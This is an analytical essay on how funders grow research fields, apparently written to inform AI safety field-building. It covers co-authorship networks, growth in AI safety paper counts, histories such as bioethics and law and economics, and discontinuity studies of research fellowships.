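If researchers left to themselves mostly write with friends of friends, a programme may add more by moving people between groups than by helping them bond within one. For example, a fellow might spend six months with each of two mentors who have never worked together. Bettencourt and Kaiser suggested in 2008 that postdoctoral researchers already connect groups this way, because they move every few years and keep writing with colleagues in both places. In support, they noted that postdoctoral posts last about a third longer in biomedicine than in physics, and that their two biomedical fields had densified more slowly than their three theoretical physics fields. They called the idea preliminary. Five fields are too few to test it, and biomedicine differs from theoretical physics in many other ways.

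### Why paying for ties may not create a field

Co-authorship can be a result of a field's success as easily as a cause of it. Bettencourt and Kaiser think that shared concepts and techniques come first and give people a reason to collaborate. Quantum computing grew slightly before 1994 but did not densify, because it had no common framework. String theory's network became much more connected after a theoretical breakthrough in 1984. If ideas drive collaboration, a funder who pays for collaboration before anyone has a good common problem is paying for an effect of a field's success, not a cause. Paying cold fusion researchers to write joint papers could have produced a giant component in their network without making their experiments any easier to reproduce.

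Success could also produce both ties and funding, since a promising subject attracts students, grants and conferences, which all lead to joint papers. Separating the causes would require comparing fields in which a funder paid for ties with similar fields in which nobody did, and none of these studies does so. A giant component also does not prove that a field exists, since Bettencourt and Kaiser noted a similar transition in the network of all United States patents.

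The history of complex-network research comes closest to evidence that funding helps a field form. Lee and colleagues observed that the giant component of its co-authorship network took shape around the time of the first international conference on the subject, in 2001, but organisers tend to hold conferences when a subject is already taking off. In early 2004, two papers by members of COSIN, a European research project, linked distant branches of the giant component. The project probably helped those people work together, but all of them already belonged to that component. Experiments that create ties at random are better evidence of what a meeting adds.

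### Counts of AI safety papers

The longest yearly series for AI safety comes from *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It covers every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model classified each paper from its title and abstract.

| Conference year | Papers on safety | Safety as a share of all papers | All papers accepted |
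|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found much the same growth at ten conferences, from 34 safety papers in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both counts used DeepSeek language models and sorted papers into almost identical categories.

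Measured growth differs considerably under a wider definition of AI safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory reports in *Still a drop in the bucket* that the number of AI safety articles grew about fourfold (312%) between 2018 and 2023, while the conference series grew elevenfold in the four years to 2023. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's systematic review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), covers 383 papers from before November 2023, and the largest group deals with noisy data and outliers. Silva and Oduro deliberately exclude most work of that kind from safety. On the wider definition, the field was already growing in 2016.

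The field has grown a great deal on any of these definitions, but the steepest rise came in 2024, after ChatGPT had made language models famous. Some of that growth would surely have happened without fellowships. The LessWrong post also searched the papers for known safety organisations, programmes and funders. In 2019, five of nine safety papers had such a connection, while in 2026 only 150 of 954 did. MATS, the mentoring programme, was the presumed lead on 48 papers over the whole period, more than any other organisation but only about 2% of the total.

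These figures understate what programmes contribute. Alumni who have moved to a university are counted under the university, and the series leaves out workshops, preprints and blog posts, where much safety research appears. Still, if 84% of recent papers have no visible link to a safety organisation or funder, field-builders should be cautious about taking credit for the trend. They may achieve more by connecting newcomers than by recruiting more of them.

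### Whether AI safety has joined up

Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) mapped co-authorship across AI safety and AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. They searched the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They labelled each paper by its mix of keywords and each author by their papers.

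In the co-authorship network, 83.1% of ties between authors stayed within AI safety or within AI ethics. This is good evidence of a divide, since the share was lower when the labels were shuffled or the network was rewired at random. But 51% of the authors had matched keywords from both fields, so the two communities overlap.

The abstract also states that 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of the bridging connections, but the detailed results are about authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When the labels are shuffled at random, the figure is still 86.4%, so nearly all of this concentration comes from the ordinary tendency of a few prolific people to connect everyone else, rather than from a special weakness in the link between safety and ethics.

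For a funder of AI safety, it matters more whether safety researchers are connected to one another, and a divide between two communities is weak evidence of that. In Roytburg and Miller's data, 40% of pairs of safety authors can reach each other within seven links. If nearly all of those pairs sit in one cluster, it must hold at least 63% of the safety authors, because 0.63 × 0.63 is about 0.40. That would put AI safety past its critical size, with a share similar to that of computer science as a whole. Ethics looks more scattered, since a random pair of ethics authors is slightly less likely to connect within five links (15.0%) than a safety author and an ethics author (16.9%).

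The 63% estimate is rough and probably too high, because the links never expire and some paths between safety researchers may run through people in ethics. The labels are also imperfect. In a test on 225 papers, the safety keywords alone wrongly matched 41% of the papers that were not about safety. The language model removed many of these errors, but the final labels still depend on keyword counts. Roytburg and Miller also excluded preprints, reasoning that preprints lack peer review and may duplicate conference papers, so their data leave out a good deal of safety research.

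The biggest omission is people with only one paper in the data. Roytburg and Miller dropped them because the network was otherwise too sparse to analyse, which removed 78% of the authors, including most newcomers. A fellow who has just published a first paper with a mentor would not appear in the network, nor would someone who wrote one safety paper and left.

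## Historical cases of fields that funders tried to grow

Histories of particular fields often show who paid for a field's growth and what the money bought, which co-authorship records seldom do. The most useful collection for a philanthropist is Muehlhauser's 2017 study, which he wrote partly to help Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, decide how to support research on risks from advanced AI. He read or skimmed more than 50 book-length histories for it. He found that the obvious methods of growing a field often work, including workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships, research centres and requests for proposals.

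This is encouraging, but "often" doesn't give us a success rate. Funders also tended to use several methods at once, so we can't tell from these histories whether the fellowships or the professorships made the fields grow. Muehlhauser acknowledges that some of his reading was shallow. He planned to spend less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement, and warned that his impressions of every other case were even more likely to be mistaken than his impressions of bioethics.

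### Bioethics

Until the 1960s, American doctors were the presumed authorities on medical ethics. Then heart transplants, dialysis and mechanical ventilators raised questions that medical training did little to answer, such as who should get a scarce machine and when to turn one off. Most doctors did not want to spend time on these questions, but theologians and philosophers did, and some began to call themselves bioethicists. When courts and government commissions needed experts in the 1970s and 1980s, the bioethicists had already done enough work to fill the role.

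Daniel Callahan, a philosopher, and Willard Gaylin, a psychiatrist, founded what became the Hastings Center in Callahan's house in 1969. Stevens (2014), in *The History of Bioethics*, reports that its first money was a loan from Callahan's mother. Within a year it had grants from John D. Rockefeller III, the Rockefeller Foundation and the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency. Its budget doubled every year until 1974 and reached $1 million by 1977. The center hired researchers, ran workshops, hosted visiting scholars and started what soon became the leading bioethics journal.

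In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation gave $1.35 million for a second institute, at Georgetown University. Three years later the Kennedy Institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. One of its early hires, Tom Beauchamp, was the main author of the Belmont Report, which set out ethical principles for research on human beings. He also co-wrote the textbook that a generation of medical students used.

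Muehlhauser estimates that funders spent $10–20 million on bioethics from the late 1960s through the 1970s, and he thinks they probably played a major part in transforming medical ethics. In a 1972 survey, none of the 94 American medical schools that replied required a course in the subject, but by 1984, 84% of schools did. He thinks the field would have grown much more slowly without philanthropy, though he says it is hard to know for sure.

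To explain why so little money went so far, Muehlhauser relies on the historian Robert Baker, who argues in *Before Bioethics* (2013) that American doctors had left a vacuum in medical ethics. From 1903 until the 1970s, the American Medical Association left each physician to interpret its ethical principles alone. European medical societies kept their authority. The Royal Dutch Medical Association, for instance, negotiated the rules on euthanasia with the legal authorities without giving bioethicists any major role. European doctors faced the same new technologies, so technology alone does not explain the rise of the American field. But nothing in Baker's account suggests that European bioethicists had similar funding, and unless they did, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the vacuum from the effect of the money.

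According to Schütz's *Strategic Ambiguity* (2023), historians broadly agree on how and when bioethics arose but still dispute why. Baker gives much of the credit to dissenters and whistleblowers in a later book, *Making Modern Medical Ethics*. Stevens stresses that some doctors had asked for outside help well before any institute existed. In 1957, for example, a congress of anaesthetists asked Pope Pius XII when they should stop trying to resuscitate a patient. Muehlhauser names the Tuskegee experiment, in which researchers left poor black men with syphilis untreated, among the scandals that created a need for bioethics. But Stevens points out that the wider public learned of it only in 1972, after both institutes had opened. The scandal therefore can't explain why the field began, though it may help explain why Congress set up a national commission on research ethics in 1974.

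This suggests that demand came first and the funders met it quickly. In 1971 the Hastings Center received about ten inquiries a day, mostly because of news stories. Callahan (2012), in *The Hastings Center and the early years of bioethics*, recalls that the early work included finding people around the country who were already interested in these problems. Without the center, many of them would probably have become full-time bioethicists later or not at all, but it did not have to persuade them that the subject mattered.

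A little evidence exists on the fellowships themselves. In 1979 four young scholars spent a year at Hastings on money from the National Endowment for the Humanities. *A Tribute to Daniel Callahan 1930-2019* (Bioethics Today, 2019), written by one of them, recalls that two of the other three went on to distinguished careers in bioethics. A philosopher who spent 1984 there wrote, in a comment on a Hastings Center anniversary essay, that affiliation alone gave people like them enough legitimacy to get job offers from medical schools. Both are grateful alumni of a selective programme, so their accounts prove little about its effect. The second account still suggests how a credential can help a field. A medical school in 1984 had few ways to judge a philosopher, and might well have hired none if Hastings had not vouched for one.

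The money also changed what bioethicists studied. An official told Hastings in 1971 that public administrators would not be very interested in its work unless it helped resolve problems. In 1975 the National Institutes of Health refused to renew a genetics grant, partly because its reviewers saw an "antitechnological" bias and partly because the center had not given screening agencies any guidelines. Hastings increasingly wrote guidelines for technologies that everyone assumed would go ahead. Callahan had wanted to ask what the new biology should be for, and said decades later that it had been harder to get money for this kind of work. Stevens is a critic of the field and may overstate how far it narrowed. But she also points out that bioethicists, or social scientists who worked alongside them, wrote most of its histories and had reasons to give its founders a large role.

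### Law and economics

Scholars of law and economics use economic reasoning to study legal rules, asking, for example, which liability rule gives people the best reason to prevent accidents. Muehlhauser's account rests mainly on one book, Steven Teles's *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008), though he thought it was perhaps the most impressive history he read.

Law and economics took shape at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. The Volker Fund, a free-market philanthropy, paid to bring one of the field's founders there. Once a few people had started, there was plenty of easy work to do. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, remembered getting tenure for telling bankruptcy lawyers that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. A major law review once accepted one of his articles four days after he had the idea. A newcomer who knew some economics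 could make a name within months, which probably attracts people more effectively than any stipend.

Henry Manne, a law professor, did most of the organising in law and economics. He raised money for seminars lasting several weeks that taught economics to law professors, and for others that taught law to economists. He founded the first law-school centre for the subject, at the University of Miami. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended his course for judges. Economists have since measured the course's effect on their rulings. Manne also started the Olin Fellowships, which paid for economics students to take a law degree. Of 33 fellows, 16 got academic posts, mostly in law schools.

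By the first section's test for a placement, 16 of 33 may be a better result than it looks. Economics students without a law degree would rarely have become law professors, so most of the 16 probably would not have entered the field anyway. The law schools would presumably have filled many of the posts with conventional lawyers, so any displacement fell largely on other kinds of legal scholarship, and law and economics gained nearly the full 16. This is an inference, since no one followed the applicants whom Manne turned down. It suggests that a fellowship adds more when it gives people a rare combination of skills than when it helps them compete for posts that similar people already want.

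The Olin Foundation, a conservative philanthropy, learned about the field from Manne and became its largest funder. In the early 1980s it began funding programmes at leading law schools. These schools train many of the professors who teach elsewhere, so a post at one can affect hiring for decades. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had programmes, other schools did not want to fall behind, and eight more got Olin programmes between 1986 and 1989. Olin and other conservative foundations spent at least $4.45 million on the field from 1985 to 1989, or over $9 million in 2017 dollars. By then the subject was already entering the mainstream of legal scholarship, so Olin deserves more credit for sustaining it than for starting it.

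In the 1970s, donors in the wider conservative legal movement spent millions on public-interest law firms, but this first generation of firms failed. They were organised by region and depended on local businesspeople, who tended to drop their free-market principles when state intervention helped their own companies. In 1980 Michael Horowitz criticised nearly all of this in a report for the Scaife Foundation, and many donors changed their strategy. A second generation of firms, organised around issues, won far more important cases at the Supreme Court. Republican presidents had appointed many more judges by then, which must have helped. Still, the donors and their aims stayed roughly the same, so the contrast is some of the better evidence in these histories that the way a funder spends matters.

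Teles warns against copying the movement's organisations. Professors and judges came to Manne's seminars because they found them intellectually stimulating, and the valuable networks were a by-product. If Teles is right, a programme that spends its time on networking sessions may produce weaker networks than one that teaches something hard and interesting.

### Geriatrics

By the early 1980s, American geriatrics, the medical care of older people, already had journals, textbooks and professional societies, but it was still small for a country whose large post-war generation would grow old. The John A. Hartford Foundation therefore gave up most of its other work to concentrate on the field. By 2012 it had made 560 grants totaling $451 million.

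The Hartford Foundation funded research centres, doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers, new curricula and the training of people who would train others. Its support covered nurses and social workers as well as doctors. Its grantees also got licensing bodies to include questions about geriatrics in medical exams, which gave medical schools a reason to teach the subject even if the foundation stopped funding them.

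Muehlhauser found that many of the grants worked well, some had disappointing results, and there is "little doubt" the field would have grown much more slowly without Hartford. His main sources were a conversation with Norman Volk, who chaired the foundation, and its 2012 annual report. Because both come from the funder, they are weak evidence of what would have happened without its grants, though they are a reasonable guide to what it paid for. The Veterans Administration, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, may have done even more for the field.

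The shortage of geriatricians continued. The geriatrician Jerry Gurwitz reported in *JAMA* in 2023 that their number in the United States fell from about 10,300 in 2000 to about 7,400 in 2022, while the older population grew substantially. Geriatricians often earn less than general internists, despite training for an extra year. Hartford could create professorships and courses, but it could not change what insurers pay for long appointments with frail patients.

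The money may still have helped. Without it, the number of specialists might have fallen further, and Hartford also wanted ordinary doctors and nurses to know more about older patients, which a count of geriatricians does not measure. But the case shows the risk of judging a field by its professorships, centres and publications, which could have looked healthy for years while young doctors were choosing other work.

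### Molecular biology

The Rockefeller Foundation's support for molecular biology is an older and more disputed case. Warren Weaver, a mathematician, took charge of the foundation's natural sciences programme in 1932. He funded biologists who would use the methods of physics and chemistry, and physicists and chemists who would study living things. In the foundation's report for 1938, he called the resulting work "molecular biology", 15 years before the discovery of the double helix.

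The historian Lily Kay estimates in *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993) that the programme spent about $25 million in the United States between 1932 and 1959. Some of the money bought instruments that few universities could afford, and some supported established scientists such as the chemist Linus Pauling at the California Institute of Technology. The foundation also gave fellowships, including one that took Max Delbrück to America in 1937, where he later led the phage group.

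Historians disagree about how much the programme caused. Robert Kohler, in *Partners in Science* (1991), portrayed Weaver as an active manager who chose a direction and built up the people and tools for it. Pnina Abir-Am had argued in 1982 that historians gave the foundation far too much credit. On this view, Weaver mostly paid to bring existing physical techniques into biology, and the foundation turned down a Cambridge group's bolder plan for an institute to combine mathematics, physics and biology. Kay thought the foundation had a large influence but pushed biology towards questions that suited its officers' hopes of controlling human behaviour.

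Delbrück's fellowship shows why the argument is hard to settle. He had already written about the physics of genes in Berlin, and he had political reasons to leave Nazi Germany, so he might have found another way out and continued the same work. But without the fellowship, he might not have arrived in California when he did and found a colleague there who was already working on phages. Weaver backed many people of this quality, and the list of grants doesn't show whether he had excellent judgement about who would succeed anyway or gave them something they could not have got elsewhere.

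### Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

Muehlhauser also studied two fields that hardly grew, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. Cryonics is the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after legal death, in the hope that future doctors can revive them. It began in the 1960s, and companies preserved only about 250 people in the following half-century. The engineer Eric Drexler set out his proposal for molecular nanotechnology in a popular 1986 book. It described tiny machines, called assemblers, that could build almost any object by placing atoms precisely. Advocates of both fields got little funding or scientific attention.

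Both sets of advocates sought publicity before they had done much technical work. They got plenty of it, which irritated scientists in neighboring fields (cryobiologists in one case, chemists in the other), some of whom wrongly assumed that the attention had brought in a lot of money. The advocates then made things worse by speaking dismissively of the established sciences, although these were the obvious places to find recruits and grants.

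According to one cryonicist's history, cryobiologists changed the rules of their professional society to keep cryonicists from joining, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so cryonicists had to build their own. The cryobiologists also urged California's funeral regulator to investigate the cryonicists and shut them down. A participant with a grievance wrote this account, so it may be one-sided. In nanotechnology, Drexler was also largely left out when the American government began a big research programme in the early 2000s, and the money went to chemistry and materials science.

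A simpler explanation is that the central claims were doubtful. Nobody knew how to revive a preserved person or build an assembler, and competent scientists tend to avoid problems they don't expect to make progress on. Muehlhauser says this might fully explain the slow growth, and he is very uncertain whether the quarrels made much difference. The two explanations also overlap, because researchers with strong results have less need of publicity, and scientists in neighbouring fields have less excuse to shut them out.

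The simpler explanation seems more likely, at least for cryonics, because more diplomatic tactics would not have produced a revived mammal. The case that tactics mattered is somewhat stronger for nanotechnology, because related work did well under other names. In a separate review, Open Philanthropy found that academics gave little explicit attention to atomically precise manufacturing, a broader term for Drexler's goal, while technologies that might lead to it, such as DNA nanotechnology, were active research fields.

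### Ten fields that set out to build a technology

In 2021 Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment tried to make such comparisons more systematic by studying ten academic fields that aim to develop a technology: AI, fusion power, quantum computing, RNA vaccines, solid-state batteries, genetic circuits, DNA nanotechnology, meat grown from cells, atomically precise manufacturing, and SENS, a programme for reversing ageing. They wanted to know when each field became self-sustaining, meaning it could attract money and people without depending on a particular small group.

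They recorded whether each of 29 factors was present in each year, usually from 1920 to 2020. The factors included an early prototype, a prestigious advocate, opposition from mainstream scientists, and at least $1 million a year (in 1990 dollars) from funders who accepted that the work might fail. They usually spent 10 to 20 hours on each field.

They judged that eight of the ten fields had become self-sustaining, the exceptions being atomically precise manufacturing and SENS. The eight took a median of 18 years from the first deliberate work to reach that point, ranging from five for genetic circuits to 63 for cultured meat. Fields with fewer than about 13 factors were very unlikely to be self-sustaining, and those with 19 or more very probably were. In the 20 years before becoming self-sustaining, most of the eight gained prototypes, practical designs, a small network of researchers and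 funding that tolerated failure. A prestigious advocate, popular appeal and international competition often came later or not at all.

All eight successful fields had at least $1 million a year in funding before they became self-sustaining, some for more than a decade. The two unsuccessful fields also had that much for a decade or more, so funding at this level may be necessary but was clearly not sufficient. Of the things all eight successes had, the two failures lacked only a prototype and freedom from mainstream scientific opposition.

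The pattern is probably not due to chance, but that doesn't mean the factors caused the success. A typical factor first appeared between a field's origin and its success in 44% of cases. If the timing were random, the chance of one factor doing so in all eight fields would be 0.44^8, or about 0.14%. Among 29 factors, random timing would produce an average of 0.04 that did so in all eight fields, but there was one (early prototypes). It would produce an average of 0.4 that did so in exactly seven, but there were three (practical designs, networks and risk-tolerant funding).

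Some of these factors are almost part of the definition of a self-sustaining field. Snodin concedes that such a field almost has to include five researchers in regular contact, which is how the study defined a network. Networks would therefore be expected to come first, so the finding does not show that paying for meetings creates fields. The same person recorded each field's factors and chose the year it became self-sustaining, and may have favoured years when several factors appeared together. Snodin looked for signs of this, found a suspicious spike in the statistics, and avoided results that depended on the exact year. When he randomly shifted the years by a few in either direction, the link with the number of factors held up reasonably well.

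The short histories that accompany the data are often more informative than the counts. Snodin and Kinniment's *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining* dates AI's start as a field to a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, partly funded by the Rockefeller Foundation, where many of the researchers met for the first time. The workshop is one of the best examples of a meeting that unified a field, but new computers, interest from military funders, and small groups that had already started to find one another also helped. Quantum computing owed more to a discovery. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to break widely used codes, and by 1996 the US government was asking for research proposals. Fellowships in the 1980s might have trained people who could use Shor's result, but they would not have created the government's demand for research.

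DNA nanotechnology makes the sharpest contrast with Drexler's field. Ned Seeman worked on it almost alone for about 20 years and produced small structures that were impressive but not practically useful. By the early 2000s the tools had improved enough for exciting results, and many other groups joined. Snodin dates the field's success to 2001, partly because the US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative was starting around then. (Muehlhauser dates the initiative's creation to 2003, when President Bush signed a law that gave it a permanent basis.) Seeman and Drexler both wanted to control matter at a very small scale, but Seeman had results to show other scientists each year, and they could repeat them. He had also picked an easier problem, so his success does not prove that Drexler would have done well by acting the same way.

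### Jobs, demand, problems and hosts

The six main cases differ much more in their circumstances than in what their funders did.

| Field | Jobs for newcomers | Outside demand | Open research problem | Host institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioethics | Two institutes, then medical schools | Doctors, courts and federal commissions | Hard cases from new medical technology | Hastings Center, Georgetown, most medical schools |
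| Law and economics | Law professorships | Law schools that competed with each other | Almost every area of law | Chicago, Miami, then elite law schools |
| Geriatrics | Academic posts, but poorly paid clinical work | An ageing population, but few young doctors | Care of patients with several illnesses | Medical, nursing and social work schools |
| Molecular biology | University science posts | Medical research funders, mainly after 1945 | The structure of proteins and genes | Caltech, Cambridge and others |
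| Cryonics | Very few | A few hundred customers | Revival, with no known route to it | Private companies |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Very few | Public interest, but little from scientists | Assemblers, with no prototype | A few small nonprofits |

Bioethics and law and economics changed the fields around them with a few million or tens of millions of dollars in funding. Geriatrics received hundreds of millions and still could not attract enough doctors. Inflation explains part of the difference in funding, and training clinicians costs more than training philosophers. But universities were also willing to hire the people whom funders had trained in bioethics and in law and economics. This fits Ben-David and Collins's argument that a new discipline needs to offer careers, and it suggests that jobs matter at least as much as the quality of a fellowship.

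Events that no funder controls can create outside demand. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who named pollution among the problems most in need of government attention rose from 17% in 1965 to 53% in 1970. About half of the 30 leading national environmental groups started between 1967 and 1973. Foundations gave seed money to nearly all the groups that began in those years, and any of these foundations could have pointed to rapid growth among its grantees. Muehlhauser nonetheless judges that the environmental movement grew mostly from the grass roots. It was a political movement rather than a research field, but a research funder can also give its grants too much credit for growth when its subject suddenly becomes popular.

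A field also needs open problems that newcomers can make progress on. Revival after cryonics is wholly unsolved, but a graduate student working on it would have had little to publish. Newcomers to law and economics could make progress readily. Host institutions matter partly because they judge whether such progress is likely. A university that creates a post expects the holder to produce results that colleagues will respect, while a private company or nonprofit need not. So the lack of a host may have been a result of the two weak fields' troubles as well as a cause.

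We can't tell which of the four conditions mattered most, because there are only six cases and the conditions tend to occur together. For example, bioethics had all four almost from the start, while cryonics had hardly any.

### The failures that nobody wrote about

Like the sociologists of specialties, Muehlhauser studied mostly successes. He took most of his candidates from earlier lists of philanthropic success stories and from *The Almanac of American Philanthropy*, and he favoured cases with good sources. This method could miss a field that a foundation supported for three years in the 1950s and then abandoned, because the only record may be in the foundation's archive.

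Missing records of failures can greatly inflate the apparent success rate. Suppose funders tried to grow 100 fields and succeeded with 20. If a historian finds records of 80% of the successes but only 10% of the failures, the sample will contain 16 successes and 8 failures. The funders' methods will appear to have worked two times in three, when they worked one time in five.

Snodin and Kinniment also found it hard to identify fields that had made some progress and then stalled. They think they knew of their two failures through communities interested in ambitious futuristic ideas. Fields that interest those communities may be unusually likely to lack prototypes and annoy mainstream scientists. These two traits separated the failures from the successes, but they may reflect how the researchers found the failures more than why fields fail.

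The lack of failed attempts in the record weakens some conclusions more than others. A few good cases are enough to show that institutes, seminars and fellowships can accompany rapid growth at low cost. Comparisons within a single history, such as the two generations of conservative law firms, are also fairly reliable. But the word "often" in Muehlhauser's finding can't be supported without a full count of attempts. A foundation that has funded new fields for decades could provide one by listing every field it tried to start, including those that failed.

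## Studies comparing fellowship winners with applicants who narrowly missed

Some large research funders have kept records of both winners and rejected applicants, and economists and sociologists have used these records to compare people who barely won an award with people who barely missed one. These comparisons deal with selection much better than the historical cases do. For example, nobody followed the economics students whom Henry Manne turned down, so we don't know how much his law fellowships did for the ones he accepted. However, nearly all of the comparisons come from large, established fields such as medical research.

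### How the comparison works

Suppose reviewers score each applicant for a fellowship from 0 to 100, and the funder can fund everyone who scores at least 70. Comparing all the winners with all the losers would mostly show that people who score 90 do better than people who score 40. But reviewers can't reliably tell a 71 from a 69, so chance largely decides which applicants near the cutoff get the fellowship.

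Regression discontinuity makes use of this. A researcher plots a later outcome, such as the number of papers each applicant published, against the score. The researcher then fits one line to the applicants below the cutoff and another to those above it. If the two lines meet at 70, the fellowship made no difference to borderline applicants. If they don't, the jump between them is the estimated effect:

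effect = lim(x↓c) E[Y | X = x] − lim(x↑c) E[Y | X = x]

Here X is the score, c is the cutoff and Y is the outcome. The first term is the average outcome as scores fall towards the cutoff from above, and the second is the average as they rise towards it from below. If the upper line reaches 6.1 papers at a score of 70 and the lower line reaches 5.2, the estimated effect is 0.9 papers.

The design is "sharp" if everyone above the cutoff wins and nobody below it does. In a "fuzzy" design, the funder makes some exceptions, so the researcher divides the jump in the outcome at the cutoff by the jump in the share of applicants who won. If 80% of applicants just above the cutoff and 20% of those just below it get the fellowship, and those just above publish 0.6 more papers on average, the effect is 0.6 / (0.8 − 0.2), or one additional paper per fellowship.

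This comparison assumes that applicants just above and just below the cutoff are otherwise alike. They won't be if staff raise their favourites' scores past the cutoff, or if everyone who reaches 70 also gets some other prize. Researchers can partly check this by looking at applicants' records from before the competition, which should show no jump at the cutoff.

The estimate applies only to applicants near the cutoff. An applicant who scored 95 might gain less from the fellowship because they already have good offers, or more because they would make better use of the freedom. The estimate is therefore more useful to a funder deciding whether to add or cut a few places than to one deciding whether to run the programme at all.

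The comparison also leaves out any effect the programme has on winners and losers alike. *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (2026) points out that a cutoff can change the incentives of everyone who faces it, so a scheme may be valuable even when applicants just above the cutoff do no better than those just below. A doctoral student who spends a month writing a research plan for a fellowship may learn a lot from it even if they are rejected.

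### Effects on publications

Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, studied every application made between 1980 and 2000 for the F32, a postdoctoral fellowship from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The F32 pays recent doctoral graduates to do research in a mentor's laboratory. Winners published about one more paper over the next five years, or 20% more. An ordinary regression gave about the same estimate as the regression discontinuity.

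The same two economists applied similar methods to the NIH's standard research grant, the R01, which pays for an independent scientist's project, including staff and equipment. A grant of roughly $1.7 million also led to about one more paper in five years, a rise of only 7%. Judging by the percentages, unfunded R01 applicants published about 14 papers in that time, compared with about five for unfunded postdocs. A two-year fellowship cost about $120,000 at 2018 prices, so fellowships probably produced around ten times as many extra papers per dollar as R01s.

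They proposed displacement as the explanation for the small R01 effect. Researchers who lose an NIH grant can often get money elsewhere, so the study in effect compares one source of funding with another. An unsuccessful applicant who then wins a foundation grant may also be taking it from a third researcher, who isn't in the data. The 7% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much research would disappear if the NIH stopped making grants.

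The fellowship result calls for similar but milder caution, because the 20% is mostly the gain from a fellowship over an ordinary postdoctoral job, not over leaving science. *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2018) reports that rejected applicants typically take a postdoctoral job on their mentor's grant, join a group training grant, seek foundation funding or apply again, though some leave academic research.

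More recent evidence on publications is less favourable. In *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, Stavropoulou and Viney (2026) studied 814 people who reached the final stage of early-career competitions at Britain's Medical Research Council between 2006 and 2016. They weighted the applicants so that winners and losers had similar ages, publications, citations and earlier research income, rather than using a cutoff. Winners later raised considerably more research money than losers, but they published no more papers and received no more citations.

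Stavropoulou and Viney excluded 45 rejected applicants who had won an early-career award from another funder. Finding other support is part of what happens to people who miss an award, and these 45 were presumably among the strongest rejected applicants. Excluding them probably made the award look more effective than it was, so the finding of no gain in papers is more believable and the finding of a gain in research income is less believable.

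In separate analyses of women and men, women who won were cited more than women who lost, with no such difference among men. In interviews, women stressed the value of protected research time, and 14 of the 24 women interviewed had taken maternity leave during their award. The need for protected time could plausibly explain a real difference between women and men. But the estimates for the two groups are imprecise and the difference between them is only borderline significant, so it would be unwise to design a fellowship around it.

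### When funders depart from the scores

Regression discontinuity needs a cutoff that the funder mostly follows. Ginther and Heggeness (2020), in *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, argue that NIH fellowships often lack one. The NIH's 27 institutes and centres make their own awards in two to four rounds a year. Outside reviewers score the applications. Staff then read the promising ones and argue for those that suit the institute's priorities, and the director or a delegate decides. Staff use more discretion over fellowships than over large grants, partly because a mistake matters less.

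Ginther and Heggeness examined 701 funding rounds from 1996 to 2008 to check whether institutes gave awards to the applicants with the best scores. Institutes followed the scores strictly in 37.5% of the rounds, but these tended to be small and contained only 10.7% of the applicants. Rounds with at most a tenth of decisions out of order, which they treated as acceptable for a fuzzy design, covered just 47.9% of applicants. Institutes could also move money into a round with a strong set of applicants, so the cutoff partly depended on who had applied.

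The objection applies to the 20% rise in papers. Jacob and Lefgren used one cutoff for each institute and year, although institutes chose winners round by round. Their applicants mostly came from earlier years than those Ginther and Heggeness studied, and staff may have followed the scores more closely or less closely in those years. The 20% is best treated as a reasonable estimate with an unknown bias. The R01 result is more reliable because staff seldom overrule the scores on those grants. The objection does not apply to the Dutch studies below, whose funders made awards strictly in rank order.

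Staff sometimes departed from the scores, "skipping" applicants who had scored well enough to win and "reaching" past them to fund people with worse scores. Ginther and Heggeness found that the reached applicants, who got the fellowship, were 5.1 percentage points less likely to win a later NIH research grant than the skipped applicants, who did not. The strengths that reviewers saw in the skipped applicants evidently mattered more for winning a later grant than the fellowship did.

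Compared with fellowship winners who had good scores, skipped applicants were 5.1 percentage points less likely to win a later research grant and 6.9 points more likely never to apply for one. This is some of the only evidence about strong applicants, whom cutoff studies can't assess. It may understate the fellowship's benefit, because at least one institute considers applicants' other funding when choosing winners, so some of those it skipped may already have had support. The two groups were about equally likely to get an R01 grant. Compared with unfunded applicants whose scores were too low, winners with good scores were 8.6 points more likely to get one, and skipped applicants were 8.3 points more likely.

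### Later grants and staying in science

Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023) did not trust the cutoff, so in *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* they matched fellowship winners with unsuccessful applicants to the same institute who had similar scores and personal characteristics. They studied 14,276 people who applied between 1996 and 2008 and tracked their grants until 2015. The fellowship raised the chance of winning a later NIH research grant by 4.0 to 6.3 percentage points and the chance of winning an R01 by 2.6 to 4.6 points. These estimates replace the higher ones in their 2018 working paper, which were 6.3 to 8.2 points and 4.6 to 6.1 points.

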